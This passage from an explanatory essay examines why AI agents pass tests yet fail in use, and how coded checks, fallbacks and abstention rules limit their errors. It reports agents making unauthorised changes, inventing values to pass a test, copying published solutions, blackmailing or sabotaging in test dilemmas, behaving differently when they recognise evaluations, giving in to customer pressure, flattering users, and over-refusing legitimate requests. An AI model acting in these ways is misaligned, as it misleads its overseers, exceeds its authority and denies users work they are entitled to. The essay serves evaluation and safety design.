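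The line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the worst claim in 100 has a one-in-10,000 chance of a bad refund and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance, −log₁₀ p falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Two more falls of a quarter give 2.25 for 10,000 claims and about 1.69 for 100,000. The worst claim in 100,000 should then have about a 2% chance of a bad refund, even though the agent may have made none in the test.

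Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous substances. Using between 100 and 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts, and came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, they did so 86% of the time. The average miss across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

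They also forecast how often models given different instructions about their job would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were more accurate, but a model's answer to such a question may not match what it does when it has tools and a long task.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in use. This assumption fails if people change their prompts after learning what works, or start using the model for something new. The method also assumes that the ten worst test prompts show how the extreme cases are distributed, so an unlucky sample can make the forecast inaccurate. The longest extrapolation was to about 1,000 times as many prompts as were tested, whereas a popular model may handle billions. Estimating the probabilities can also take a lot of computation. In one realistic experiment,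 each of 10,000 prompts was run at least 100 times.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate each prompt's risk with less computation. Its forecasts for new prompts were reliable in a test with 7,725 prompts, but the test used 30% of the prompts to predict the other 70%, a much shorter extrapolation than in Jones and colleagues' work.

This method wouldn't work on the refund script, which either pays a given claim every time or refuses it every time. A correct answer from the script doesn't show a tester how close it came to a wrong one. An agent's scores do show this, even if its operator makes it deterministic. In Utah, for example, Nolla could run its AI 100 times on each of its first 500 patients' records. If the AI chose the right cream 97 times and an unsuitable one 3 times for some of those patients, the physicians would learn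 of a risk that 500 correct prescriptions had not revealed.

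## Why an agent can pass its tests and still make these errors

If the answer key is wrong, or later claims differ from those in the test, the shop's manager could collect 30,000 passing results and still not know how often the agent makes mistakes. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the new results would have the same flaw.

### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose the manager makes an answer key by running 1,000 old claims through the refund script. The script refuses the kettle claim, so the key lists a refusal as the right answer. An agent that honours the promise loses a mark, so if the manager chooses the agent with the highest score, she may well choose one that repeats the script's mistake.

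Many of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test, had faults of this sort. A 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues left those 24 out. In a separate audit, reported in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25. The answer key conflicted with the airline's policy in nine tasks, the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions in eight, and the database or the grading was wrong in eight.

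Kirgis and colleagues then estimated how often 13 models would complete a task five times out of five. The average was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The sound tasks make up half the test, so they account for 20 of the 20.8 points, which leaves an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Part of the gain may come from dropping tasks that were hard rather than faulty, because the auditors began their search with tasks that almost every model failed, though they checked each suspect task by hand.

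These faults mostly made agents look worse than they were. They also made agents look overconfident, because an agent that is sure of a right answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that the agents' stated confidence matched their results better on the sound tasks than on the full test.

Graders can also pass bad work or fail good work. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public tests of applying written policies and found both kinds of mistake. In one tax problem, the form says to subtract $8,192 from $7,102 and to enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the answer key didn't change the negative result to zero and carried −$1,090 forward. The key shows a refund of $387 when the taxpayer actually owes $703, so a model that follows the form fails. The same omission affected 27 of that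 test's 300 answers. A grader for another tax test deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Correcting that grader raised three models' scores by more than 80 percentage points each.

The wrongly generous graders included these:

- In a simulated office, the agent must tell each manager what some equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Replies with the right cost and the opposite verdict on the budget got full marks.
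- A scheduling task allows at most one hour between requests, but its grader accepts gaps of up to 24 hours.
- A test of questions about policy documents leaves unanswered questions out of the average. A system that crashed on the hard questions would score better than one that answered them wrongly.

Xiao and Cai wrote the replies and schedules themselves to probe the graders, so these cases don't show how often real agents benefit. They also didn't pick the cases at random, so the cases don't show how common faults are. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports an automated audit of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, which found major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% for mathematics, where most answers are numbers, and 42.2% for safety and alignment, where a grader often has to assess behaviour. These rates are approximate because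 an automated auditor also makes mistakes.

Wrongly passed runs are probably harder to find, because auditors tend to start with failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 150 runs that graders had marked as failed. Such an audit can find good work that graders rejected, but not bad work that they accepted. One measure of wrongly accepted work comes from SWE-Bench, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed.

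A script can also pass because of a bad key, as the refund script does when it passes all eight of its tests but refuses the kettle. Xiao and Cai found a rule-based tax program that gave the right answer by making two mistakes. It should have allowed $2,000 for a taxpayer, Alice, and $2,000 for her dependent father, Bob. Instead it counted Bob twice and left out Alice, which also comes to $4,000. They could confirm this by removing the duplicate, which lowered the total.

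### A correct refund can hide an unauthorised step

The agent correctly refunds $80 for the kettle, but it also emails the customer's chat log to the manufacturer, which nobody asked it to do. A grader that checks only whether the customer received $80 will pass the agent however many times the test runs.

To catch the email, a tester has to list the changes the agent may make and compare them with everything it did. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) did this for 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. If W is the set of changes the agent made and A the set that its user authorised, the unauthorised changes are

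W \ A

which means everything in W that is not in A. A program works this out from the record of tool calls and checks separately whether the agent reached the goal. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage. An agent that sends the reply and also comments on a linked internal ticket reaches the goal but exceeds its authority.

Eleven models reached the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs, but 12.8% of those successful runs included an unauthorised change. The successful runs include every run of 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, because the tests for these tasks set no goal other than asking the user what they meant. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but there are two emails with that title, and the agent had instructions to ask which one the user meant. On the 156 clear tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

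The test measured whether changes were authorised, not whether they caused harm, and an extra comment on a ticket may harm no one. But about half of the runs with an unauthorised change had effects visible to people outside the organisation.

An agent can also get the right result without doing the work. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found the solutions to cybersecurity challenges in online blogs. These agents earn the same marks as agents that work out the solutions, but they won't find a published answer to a customer's claim next month. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a similar shortcut in a test of reproducing research, where an agent running DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get a script to work, so it edited the file and typed in invented values.

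### Agents that score alike and act differently

Suppose that in all the shop's test claims, customers with a promise from staff wrote politely and customers without one were rude. One agent has learned to look for the promise, and another to reward politeness. Both score 100%, and would do so on a million more claims with the same pattern. They will first disagree when a rude customer has a promise or a polite one doesn't.

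Rewarding politeness here is an example of shortcut learning. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained groups of image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. The classifiers scored almost the same on ordinary test images but differed much more on unusual ones, such as eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. They called the problem underspecification, because many mappings fit the training data and the test equally well, and which one the developer gets depends on chance.

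Two scripts can also give the same results on every test and differ elsewhere. For instance, one might pay on day 30 and the other not, and nobody tests day 30. A programmer can find that difference by comparing two lines of code. To find such a difference between agents, a tester has to guess which features that usually appear together might appear separately, and write claims that have one without the other. The manager would learn more about how politeness affects the agent's decisions from two such claims than from another 30,000 ordinary ones.

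Recent agents with similar success rates can differ widely in how often they make unauthorised changes. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Ambiguous tasks don't explain the whole gap, because on the 156 clear tasks DeepSeek still made unauthorised changes in about 20 runs and GPT-5.4 in about 3, calculated from the published rates.

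Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in the airline test. They counted how often each agent gave in on 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, and both models are old.

These comparisons show that a manager who chose between the agents by their scores would have had no warning of the difference. They do not prove that shortcuts were responsible. D'Amour's classifiers differed only by chance, but the models in each pair here come from different companies, which trained them on different data for different purposes.

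### When training resembles the test

A test score is useful because it helps predict how an agent will behave in situations outside the test. Training the agent on cases like those in the test can make the score a poor guide to other situations. If the shop trains its agent on 10,000 variations of the kettle claim, the agent will probably pass a test on that claim, but the manager will learn little from the result about how the agent treats a customer who received the wrong item.

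Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured this at Anthropic. Their test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it on thousands of similar dilemmas:

| Training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
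| None of this kind | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI that resists the temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | about 1% |

The last row shows the problem almost gone, but separate automated audits of other situations showed no corresponding improvement. Kutasov and colleagues call this sort of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

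Training on a far smaller set of conversations, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, produced the same drop on the test. The resulting model also did better on the audits. So training doesn't always invalidate a test, and a better score means more when the training looked nothing like the test.

A released model shows the same pattern. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like dilemmas, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

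Programmers can fit a script to its tests in the same way, by adding a special condition for each case it fails. Anyone who reads the code can see these conditions, such as a line that applies only to an $80 kettle. An agent's training leaves no such line, so the developer has to keep some tests separate from the training data and use them to check whether the agent has only learned to pass the others.

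### When the test differs from the job

Even with a correct answer key and uncontaminated test data, a test may be shorter, tidier or less adversarial than the job. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, small models made more mistakes on the same steps when those steps were part of a longer task, so a test on short tasks would have underestimated their error rate on long ones.

Differences in the data seem to matter little, at least for the changes researchers have tried. Rabanser and colleagues altered date formats, renamed fields and reordered information in the agents' tools, and most models lost little accuracy. Real customers may be a bigger problem, because a shop's customers can learn which arguments work and tell each other, while only some of the simulated airline passengers press for exceptions.

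Testers also usually remove real consequences by disconnecting the payment tool or inventing the customers. An agent told that nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid, and what it was told may be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were attacking a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet and so to real systems.

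Models can also sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour in response. Anthropic found signs that recognition had influenced a choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema complains that Anthropic hasn't published how large the effect on behaviour is, or in which direction it goes. The 43% doesn't mean that the model would have behaved worse in 43% of real cases. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the effects so far as modest, but noted that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use.

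If an agent does behave differently when it recognises a test, running more copies of a recognisable test will only measure its test behaviour more precisely. Rule-based software can have the same fault. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Someone had to write that condition, whereas a model can learn in training to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

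### Results that people overrule or misread

The people in charge can also discount a useful warning from a test. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, agreeing with their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before the release.

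| Check before release | What it showed | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets | Generally good results | None of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small group of users | They seemed to like the new version | Approval was part of what the trial measured |
| Expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |

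The testers hadn't identified sycophancy. Some were more worried about changes in tone and style, and OpenAI had to decide whether this vague unease should outweigh good test results. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

Part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had seemed helpful on its own, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The model had been trained to win users' approval, and the trial, which relied partly on the same kind of rating, showed that it did. A trial with ten times as many users would mostly have confirmed that result.

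OpenAI watched how people used the model and what they said about it for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behaviour problems can now block a release even when the metrics are good.

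Users noticed the flattery quickly because it appears in the conversation itself. They might take much longer to notice a refund that the agent reported but never paid. Mittal and colleagues surveyed experienced users, who tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice.

Ignored warnings are an old problem, as Knight Capital's 97 unread emails show, and they fit the continuity view well. The less familiar problem at OpenAI was that no one could look up what the combined changes would do, so staff who sensed something was wrong had only their impressions to weigh against the scores.

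People can also conclude more from a good result than it supports. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers didn't intend. The report lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. In October, METR published an outside assessment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

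That reason will weaken as the models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change. The judgement concerns catastrophes, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent mishandles a refund.

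### What better tests catch

Testing is still useful. People found most of these faults by testing in a different way, and several of the methods are cheap enough for an ordinary firm to use.

Running the same case repeatedly can expose errors even without an answer key. If a claim has one right outcome and two runs produce different outcomes, at least one is wrong. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) mentions a New York City government chatbot that gave ten journalists different, incorrect answers to the same question. Asking it the question ten times before launch would probably have revealed the inconsistency. Repetition doesn't expose an error that the agent makes every time, such as always refusing the kettle.

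Varying a test case catches some errors that repeating it misses. If the tester rewrites a polite message rudely and the decision changes, the agent has been using the politeness. Rabanser and colleagues used this method to show that agents are sensitive to wording. The method only tests the features that the tester thinks to vary, and it can't detect a mistake in the answer key. If the key wrongly lists refusal as the correct decision for the kettle, an agent that refuses will pass on all ten wordings.

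Kirgis and colleagues found the faulty airline tasks and the agents that gave in to pressure by reading whole transcripts, which show what happened between the request and the result. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that reviewers found one agent that refunded $200 where the rules allowed $100, and another that charged $2,010 to a customer with a budget of $1,000. Pass-or-fail scoring counts errors like these the same as a misspelt name.

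Language models read most of the transcripts, since few firms could pay people to read thousands of them. Critics object that the reviewing model may be as unreliable as the agent. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one kind of behaviour in a finished record is much easier than completing a long task, and they recommend checking a sample of the model's labels against people's. Their answer seems right for behaviour that someone has thought to look for. The reviewer also needs all the transcripts, which can be hard to assemble.

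Anthropic's search for break-ins shows how much this method can cover and how it can fail. AI agents first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and staff discovered a fourth incident there only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that had them. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Claude would not have reviewed the transcript of an incident that left none of those signs.

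Replaying real traffic addresses the gap between test cases and actual ones. The shop could run a new agent on last month's claims, with the payment tool disconnected, to see what it would have done. In June 2026, OpenAI described a way of simulating deployment before release. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a forum essay, the method used about 1.3 million conversations, and the median error in its predictions was a factor of 1.5. If it predicted a fault in one message in 10,000, the true rate would be between about one in 6,700 and one in 15,000 roughly half the time. The method couldn't measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million messages a day would still produce 500 bad ones.

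Replaying old conversations can miss errors too. The customers were answering the old agent, so their next messages may make no sense after a different reply. Last month's claims also won't include new problems, such as a postal strike next month. Someone still has to decide what counts as a fault. Replayed conversations might have shown OpenAI that its update flattered people, but only if the company had measured flattery.

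None of these studies examines whether agents that pass their tests fail in use more often than scripts that pass theirs, but the same method could help find out. The shop could run last month's claims through both systems and have staff review every claim on which they disagree, without telling staff which system made which decision. If the systems disagreed on 60 claims out of 10,000, the review would take a few hours. Staff would also need to check a random sample of the claims on which the systems agree, because if both systems refused the kettle claim, a review of only the disagreements would miss it.

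## Whether fixed rules around an agent remove its errors

The shop could let its agent judge each claim and use ordinary code to limit what the agent can do. Each of the three views supports this arrangement. If agents fail in new ways, they need a safeguard outside the model. If most harm comes from missing constraints, someone should write those constraints and have a program enforce them. If agents handle awkward claims better than scripts do, the shop should keep that advantage and cap the cost of the remaining errors.

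Putting the limits in the agent's instructions helps but leaves many violations. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 a written policy in every episode and sent it requests designed to elicit violations. The model still carried out a forbidden action in 13% to 15% of the episodes with such requests, and it refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Ordinary customers would elicit fewer violations.

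### Permissions and coded checks

The simplest limit is to withhold tools and data. The refund agent doesn't need to delete orders or export the customer list, so its account shouldn't allow either. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. But restricting permissions can also block legitimate work. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could read records but not change them, and success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where the tasks rarely required a change, it stayed at about 75%.

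A refund agent has to pay people, so the shop needs to check individual payments. When the model proposes a payment, the surrounding software can pass it to a small program before running it:

```
if the order belongs to someone else:         block
if paid_on_order + amount > price:            block
if paid_on_order + amount > 200:              send to staff
if paid_today + amount > 30000:               stop all payments
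otherwise:                                    pay
```

The program takes these facts from the shop's database, so the agent can't get a payment through by claiming that the customer owns the order. It stops a $500 refund. It also catches a $240 refund split into two payments of $120, because it adds up what the shop has already paid on the order.

Suppose a customer who has worn a $150 coat for a year threatens to leave a bad review, and the agent gives in and agrees to a refund. The program pays it, because none of its conditions concern the reason for a refund. The program also stops the $240 refund for a faulty coffee machine, although that customer deserves the money.

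Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) proved in *PolicyGuard* that a check limited to the agent's tool call can't avoid some errors. The same call, such as a $150 refund on a particular order, can follow a conversation that justifies it or one that doesn't. The check has to treat both cases the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. If 90% of such calls are justified, the best it can do is pass them all and be wrong 10% of the time. More computation doesn't help, because the missing information is in the conversation. Of the 43 requirements they counted in the airline policy of a customer-service test, 29 depended on the dialogue or on what the agent had looked up earlier.

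Code can recover some of that history. Sankar and colleagues' program keeps a log, so a rule can require that the agent looked up an order before changing it. The program also records each payment before sending it, which stops the agent from paying again when the first payment's outcome is unknown. But no simple condition can determine whether a customer's explanation is good.

### A simple fallback

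Blocking an action doesn't determine what should happen instead. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha describes engineers who have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or alter any. A verified check then tests whether the list is in order. If the fast program is late or its list is out of order, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

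Sorting is unusual because checking an answer is much easier than producing one. In flight control, nobody may be able to tell whether a command is the best one. Sha's Simplex design therefore has a monitor check whether the aircraft would remain in a state that a simple, trusted controller could handle, which is easier to determine. Sha writes that "if a command might lead to instability, we always reject it". The monitor allows any other command, even though it may not be the best one. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated controller for normal flight and a second one based on the older 747's well-understood control laws. The sophisticated controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the second can handle.

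In the shop, the agent would be the sophisticated controller and the old refund script could be the trusted one. If the agent crashed or proposed a payment outside the limits, the script would decide the claim. The script would still reject the kettle claim, but the customer would be no worse off than before the shop bought the agent.

The analogy is weaker in one respect, because the 777's second controller can take over and keep the aircraft stable, whereas the script can't retrieve money the agent has already paid out. The shop therefore has to define its safe region by how much it can afford to lose. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the design to systems with learned components, notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use.

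### Making actions reversible

The shop could also hold each refund for a day before the money leaves its account, so that a clerk who notices a run of bad refunds can cancel them. This works because the hold is in the payment system. Restoring the agent to an earlier state is less effective. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

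A restored agent may also repeat a payment that has already gone through. Conventional software prevents this by attaching an identifier to each request and ignoring duplicates. An agent writes the request again from scratch, and the new request may not match the old identifier.

Agents can also take steps in the wrong order. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveller asking agents to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancelled the flight before finding that no window seat was available, then reported the problem. A coded rule could require the agent to secure the new seat before cancelling the old flight.

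### What coded checks prevent and what they cost

Several 2026 experiments used τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service test τ-bench, to compare agents with and without coded checks on the same tasks. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn the written policies into rules and a program remove the defective ones. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four checks by hand for the airline tasks and used a corrected version of the test.

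| Experiment | Agent's model | Violations, without and with checks | Tasks completed, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues, three industries | Five Qwen models | At least 33 calls; none | 72.7%; 70.9% |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | gemma-4-26B | 66.3% of changes; 2.6% | 39.2%; 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, retail | gemma-4-26B | 30.8% of changes; 6.9% | 52.4%; 50.2% |
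| Reddy and colleagues, airline | GPT-4o-mini | Not compared | 29.6%; 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline | GPT-5.2 | Not compared | 61.2%; 71.6% |

Sankar and colleagues' count of zero violations is less impressive than it looks, because they counted violations with the same coded policy that they enforced. A language model that judged the runs against the full written policy flagged 9.7% of runs without checks and 6.5% of runs with checks, though it made some mistakes. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, which is a better test. Their airline figure depends on how strictly one reads the policy. If a customer's single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rate without checks drops from 66.3% to 36.8%, while the rate with checks stays at 2.6%.

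Checks can raise the number of completed tasks because blocking a forbidden cancellation gives the agent another chance, whereas allowing it leaves the airline's records wrong and fails the task. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, the agent also made 116 changes with the checks, compared with 353 without them. The gains did not appear in retail, where many of the tools already reject forbidden changes.

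The value of a check depends heavily on how well it is written. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked action with the correct solution. Their cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked an action, and it produced most of the improvement. Their baggage check was right 2 of the 42 times it blocked one.

Checks that block legitimate actions can cause more failures than they prevent. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, an existing set of coded checks on the details of each call. The share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 52% with GPT-5.4 but fell from 72% to 58% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the 26 tasks that required a change, Sonnet succeeded every time on 13 without the checks and on only 5 with them. A better agent commits fewer violations for a check to prevent, but a badly written rule still blocks its legitimate actions. GPT-5.2's gain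 in the table shows that good checks can still help a fairly capable model, although Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test.

An agent also has to respond sensibly after a rule blocks its action. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the same check repeatedly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts. Sankar and colleagues found that telling the agent which rule it had broken reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Even then, agents met the missing requirement and completed the action in only 9.1% of cases. Many of the other actions were ones they should never have taken.

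Yu and colleagues' coded checks took only about three millionths of a second per decision. When the team used a language model as the checker instead, conversations took 74% longer and the agent completed about as many tasks. But a model can read the conversation, and Kang and colleagues' model-based checker raised Sonnet's score from 72% to 78%, whereas the coded checks had lowered it. Small models do much worse in this role. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) used two small open models as both agents and checkers. The checkers intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but token use at least doubled, and agents completed at most 21% of the tasks in which a checker had blocked an action.

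### Whether an agent knows when to ask

The shop could tell the agent to pass a claim to staff whenever it is unsure. This works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. An agent that decides 97% of claims correctly and reports 97% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which claims to refer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point and describes a more suitable measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

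In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well three leading models from late 2025 could predict success on 100 difficult coding tasks. The models' estimates had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64 before they started and 0.51 to 0.58 when they reviewed finished work, where 0.5 is chance. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 22% of the time but predicted 77% on review. Two of the models usually grew less confident as a task went on, but by about the same amount whether they were going to succeed or fail.

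Suppose the refund agent gets 30 claims in 1,000 wrong, and the shop refers the 100 that the agent is least sure about. Referring 100 at random would catch 3 errors on average. If the confidence scores for right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width, the shop would catch about 6 errors with an AUROC of 0.62 and about 20 with an AUROC of 0.9. Newer models may do better than those Kaddour and colleagues tested, and refunds may be easier to assess than code, but the shop should measure how well the agent's confidence scores identify its errors before relying on them.

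Referral can also withhold correct answers, even when it reduces errors. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports a method that cut wrong answers to questions by about a third but withheld 12.3% of answers, some of which would have been right. It withheld roughly three answers for each error avoided.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose a pause that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. They argue that developers reward agents for carrying on regardless, because many benchmarks give a lucky guess full marks and a sensible question none. Under their scheme, which they call informed abstention, code around the agent stops an action when a specific precondition is missing:

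- Information is missing, as when a customer has two orders and hasn't said which one to refund. The agent asks.
- The agent can't confirm a fact, such as whether the bank accepted a payment. It checks once more, then hands the case to a person.
- Nobody has authorised the action, as when the customer hasn't agreed to take store credit. The agent states what it is about to do and waits for approval.

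In one study, seven models faced 120 scenarios in which the agent should have stopped and 24 in which it should have gone ahead. Without any special instructions, GPT-4o stopped in 64 of the 120 and completed 19 of the 24. With instructions to be careful, it stopped in 100 but completed only 1, because it kept refusing users who had already given their approval. With checks in the surrounding software, it stopped in 108 and completed 22. The other models stopped about as often with the checks and completed between 18 and 22.

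The test favoured the scheme because the researchers built the scenarios around the same three gaps that the checks look for. Another language model checked for authorisation, so the safeguard wasn't purely rule-based. Still, the result supports making an agent pause when a named condition is met, rather than telling it to be cautious.

Liu and colleagues' broader test suggests that agents need the help. It has 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. Skill at holding back was largely independent of skill at completing tasks, so more capable models may not fix the problem by themselves.

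However, informed abstention doesn't catch errors of judgement, because it stops an agent only when the agent lacks something it needs. If the chat log contains the promise about the kettle and the policy makes such promises binding, no precondition is missing, and the agent can still wrongly refuse the customer. To catch that error, the shop would have to foresee it and write a rule that sends staff every refusal involving a promise.

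### Do the checks bring back the faults of written rules?

A critic can object that the shop bought an agent because it couldn't write adequate rules, yet now relies on written rules to make the agent safe. Yu and colleagues' draft rules show that this problem occurs in practice. One policy required authenticating customers before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two that perform authentication, so no conversation could have progressed. When the researchers switched off their program for catching such defects, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't work at all.

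Some faults remained in the finished rules. The airline rules refused cabin upgrades that the policy allowed, and comparing them with the researchers' hand-written rules didn't reveal the mistake because both sets contained it. Formal proof doesn't solve this problem either. Sankar and colleagues proved that their program enforces a policy exactly as coded, but a person still has to make sure that the code matches the written policy.

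Sha's design suggests in reply that the check doesn't have to decide the case. One of Sha's examples is a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify a patient's judgement about when to press the button, so the designers have to make the pump safe even when the patient presses it unwisely. Likewise, a $200 limit works without determining who deserves a refund. If it stops a deserving customer's refund, a clerk can approve the payment, so the error causes only a delay.

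This reply is convincing for simple caps, but it doesn't cover most of the checks in the experiments, which decided whether a customer was eligible for a cancellation or a baggage allowance. Those checks are meant to produce the right decision in each case, so a badly written one can wrongly refuse a customer, just as a script can.

Even with each refund capped at $200, 10,000 wrong refunds could cost $2 million, so the shop also needs a limit on the daily total. If its refunds normally come to $20,000 a day, the $30,000 limit in the program above would hold the worst day's loss to that amount. Knight Capital had a limit of this kind but had not connected it to its trading system. A daily limit can also block valid refunds when a postal strike produces a rush of claims.

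Caps on payments don't help a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refuses, because the agent can refuse a claim without calling the payment tool. They also don't stop the agent from telling her that $80 is on its way when it isn't, or from wrongly refunding the worn $150 coat. The shop can afford that refund, but it is still an error, and another customer with a coat in the same condition may get nothing.

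### Where such limits are enough

Fixed limits are enough when a program can detect the worst outcome from the data it can read, stopping is safe, and the organisation can tolerate the errors that the limits miss. Small refunds meet these conditions if the shop cares mainly about its losses. So do purchases within a budget and changes to a copy of a document that someone can restore. Utah's short list of acne treatments is such a limit, although it can't ensure that the AI picks the right one.

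Fixed rules are not enough when the harm lies in the reason for a decision. If Michigan had capped every fraud penalty at $500, its system would still have falsely accused thousands of people of fraud. Fixed rules are also not enough when stopping is dangerous, as it can be for a car halfway through an intersection, or when a single permitted action does lasting damage, such as sending a customer's medical details to the wrong person.

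Some decisions can be split between an agent and a person. A benefits agency could let an agent approve claims up to a fixed amount and require a person to decide every refusal and every accusation of fraud. The cap would limit what wrong approvals cost the agency. Claimants would depend on staff having enough time to examine each case properly.
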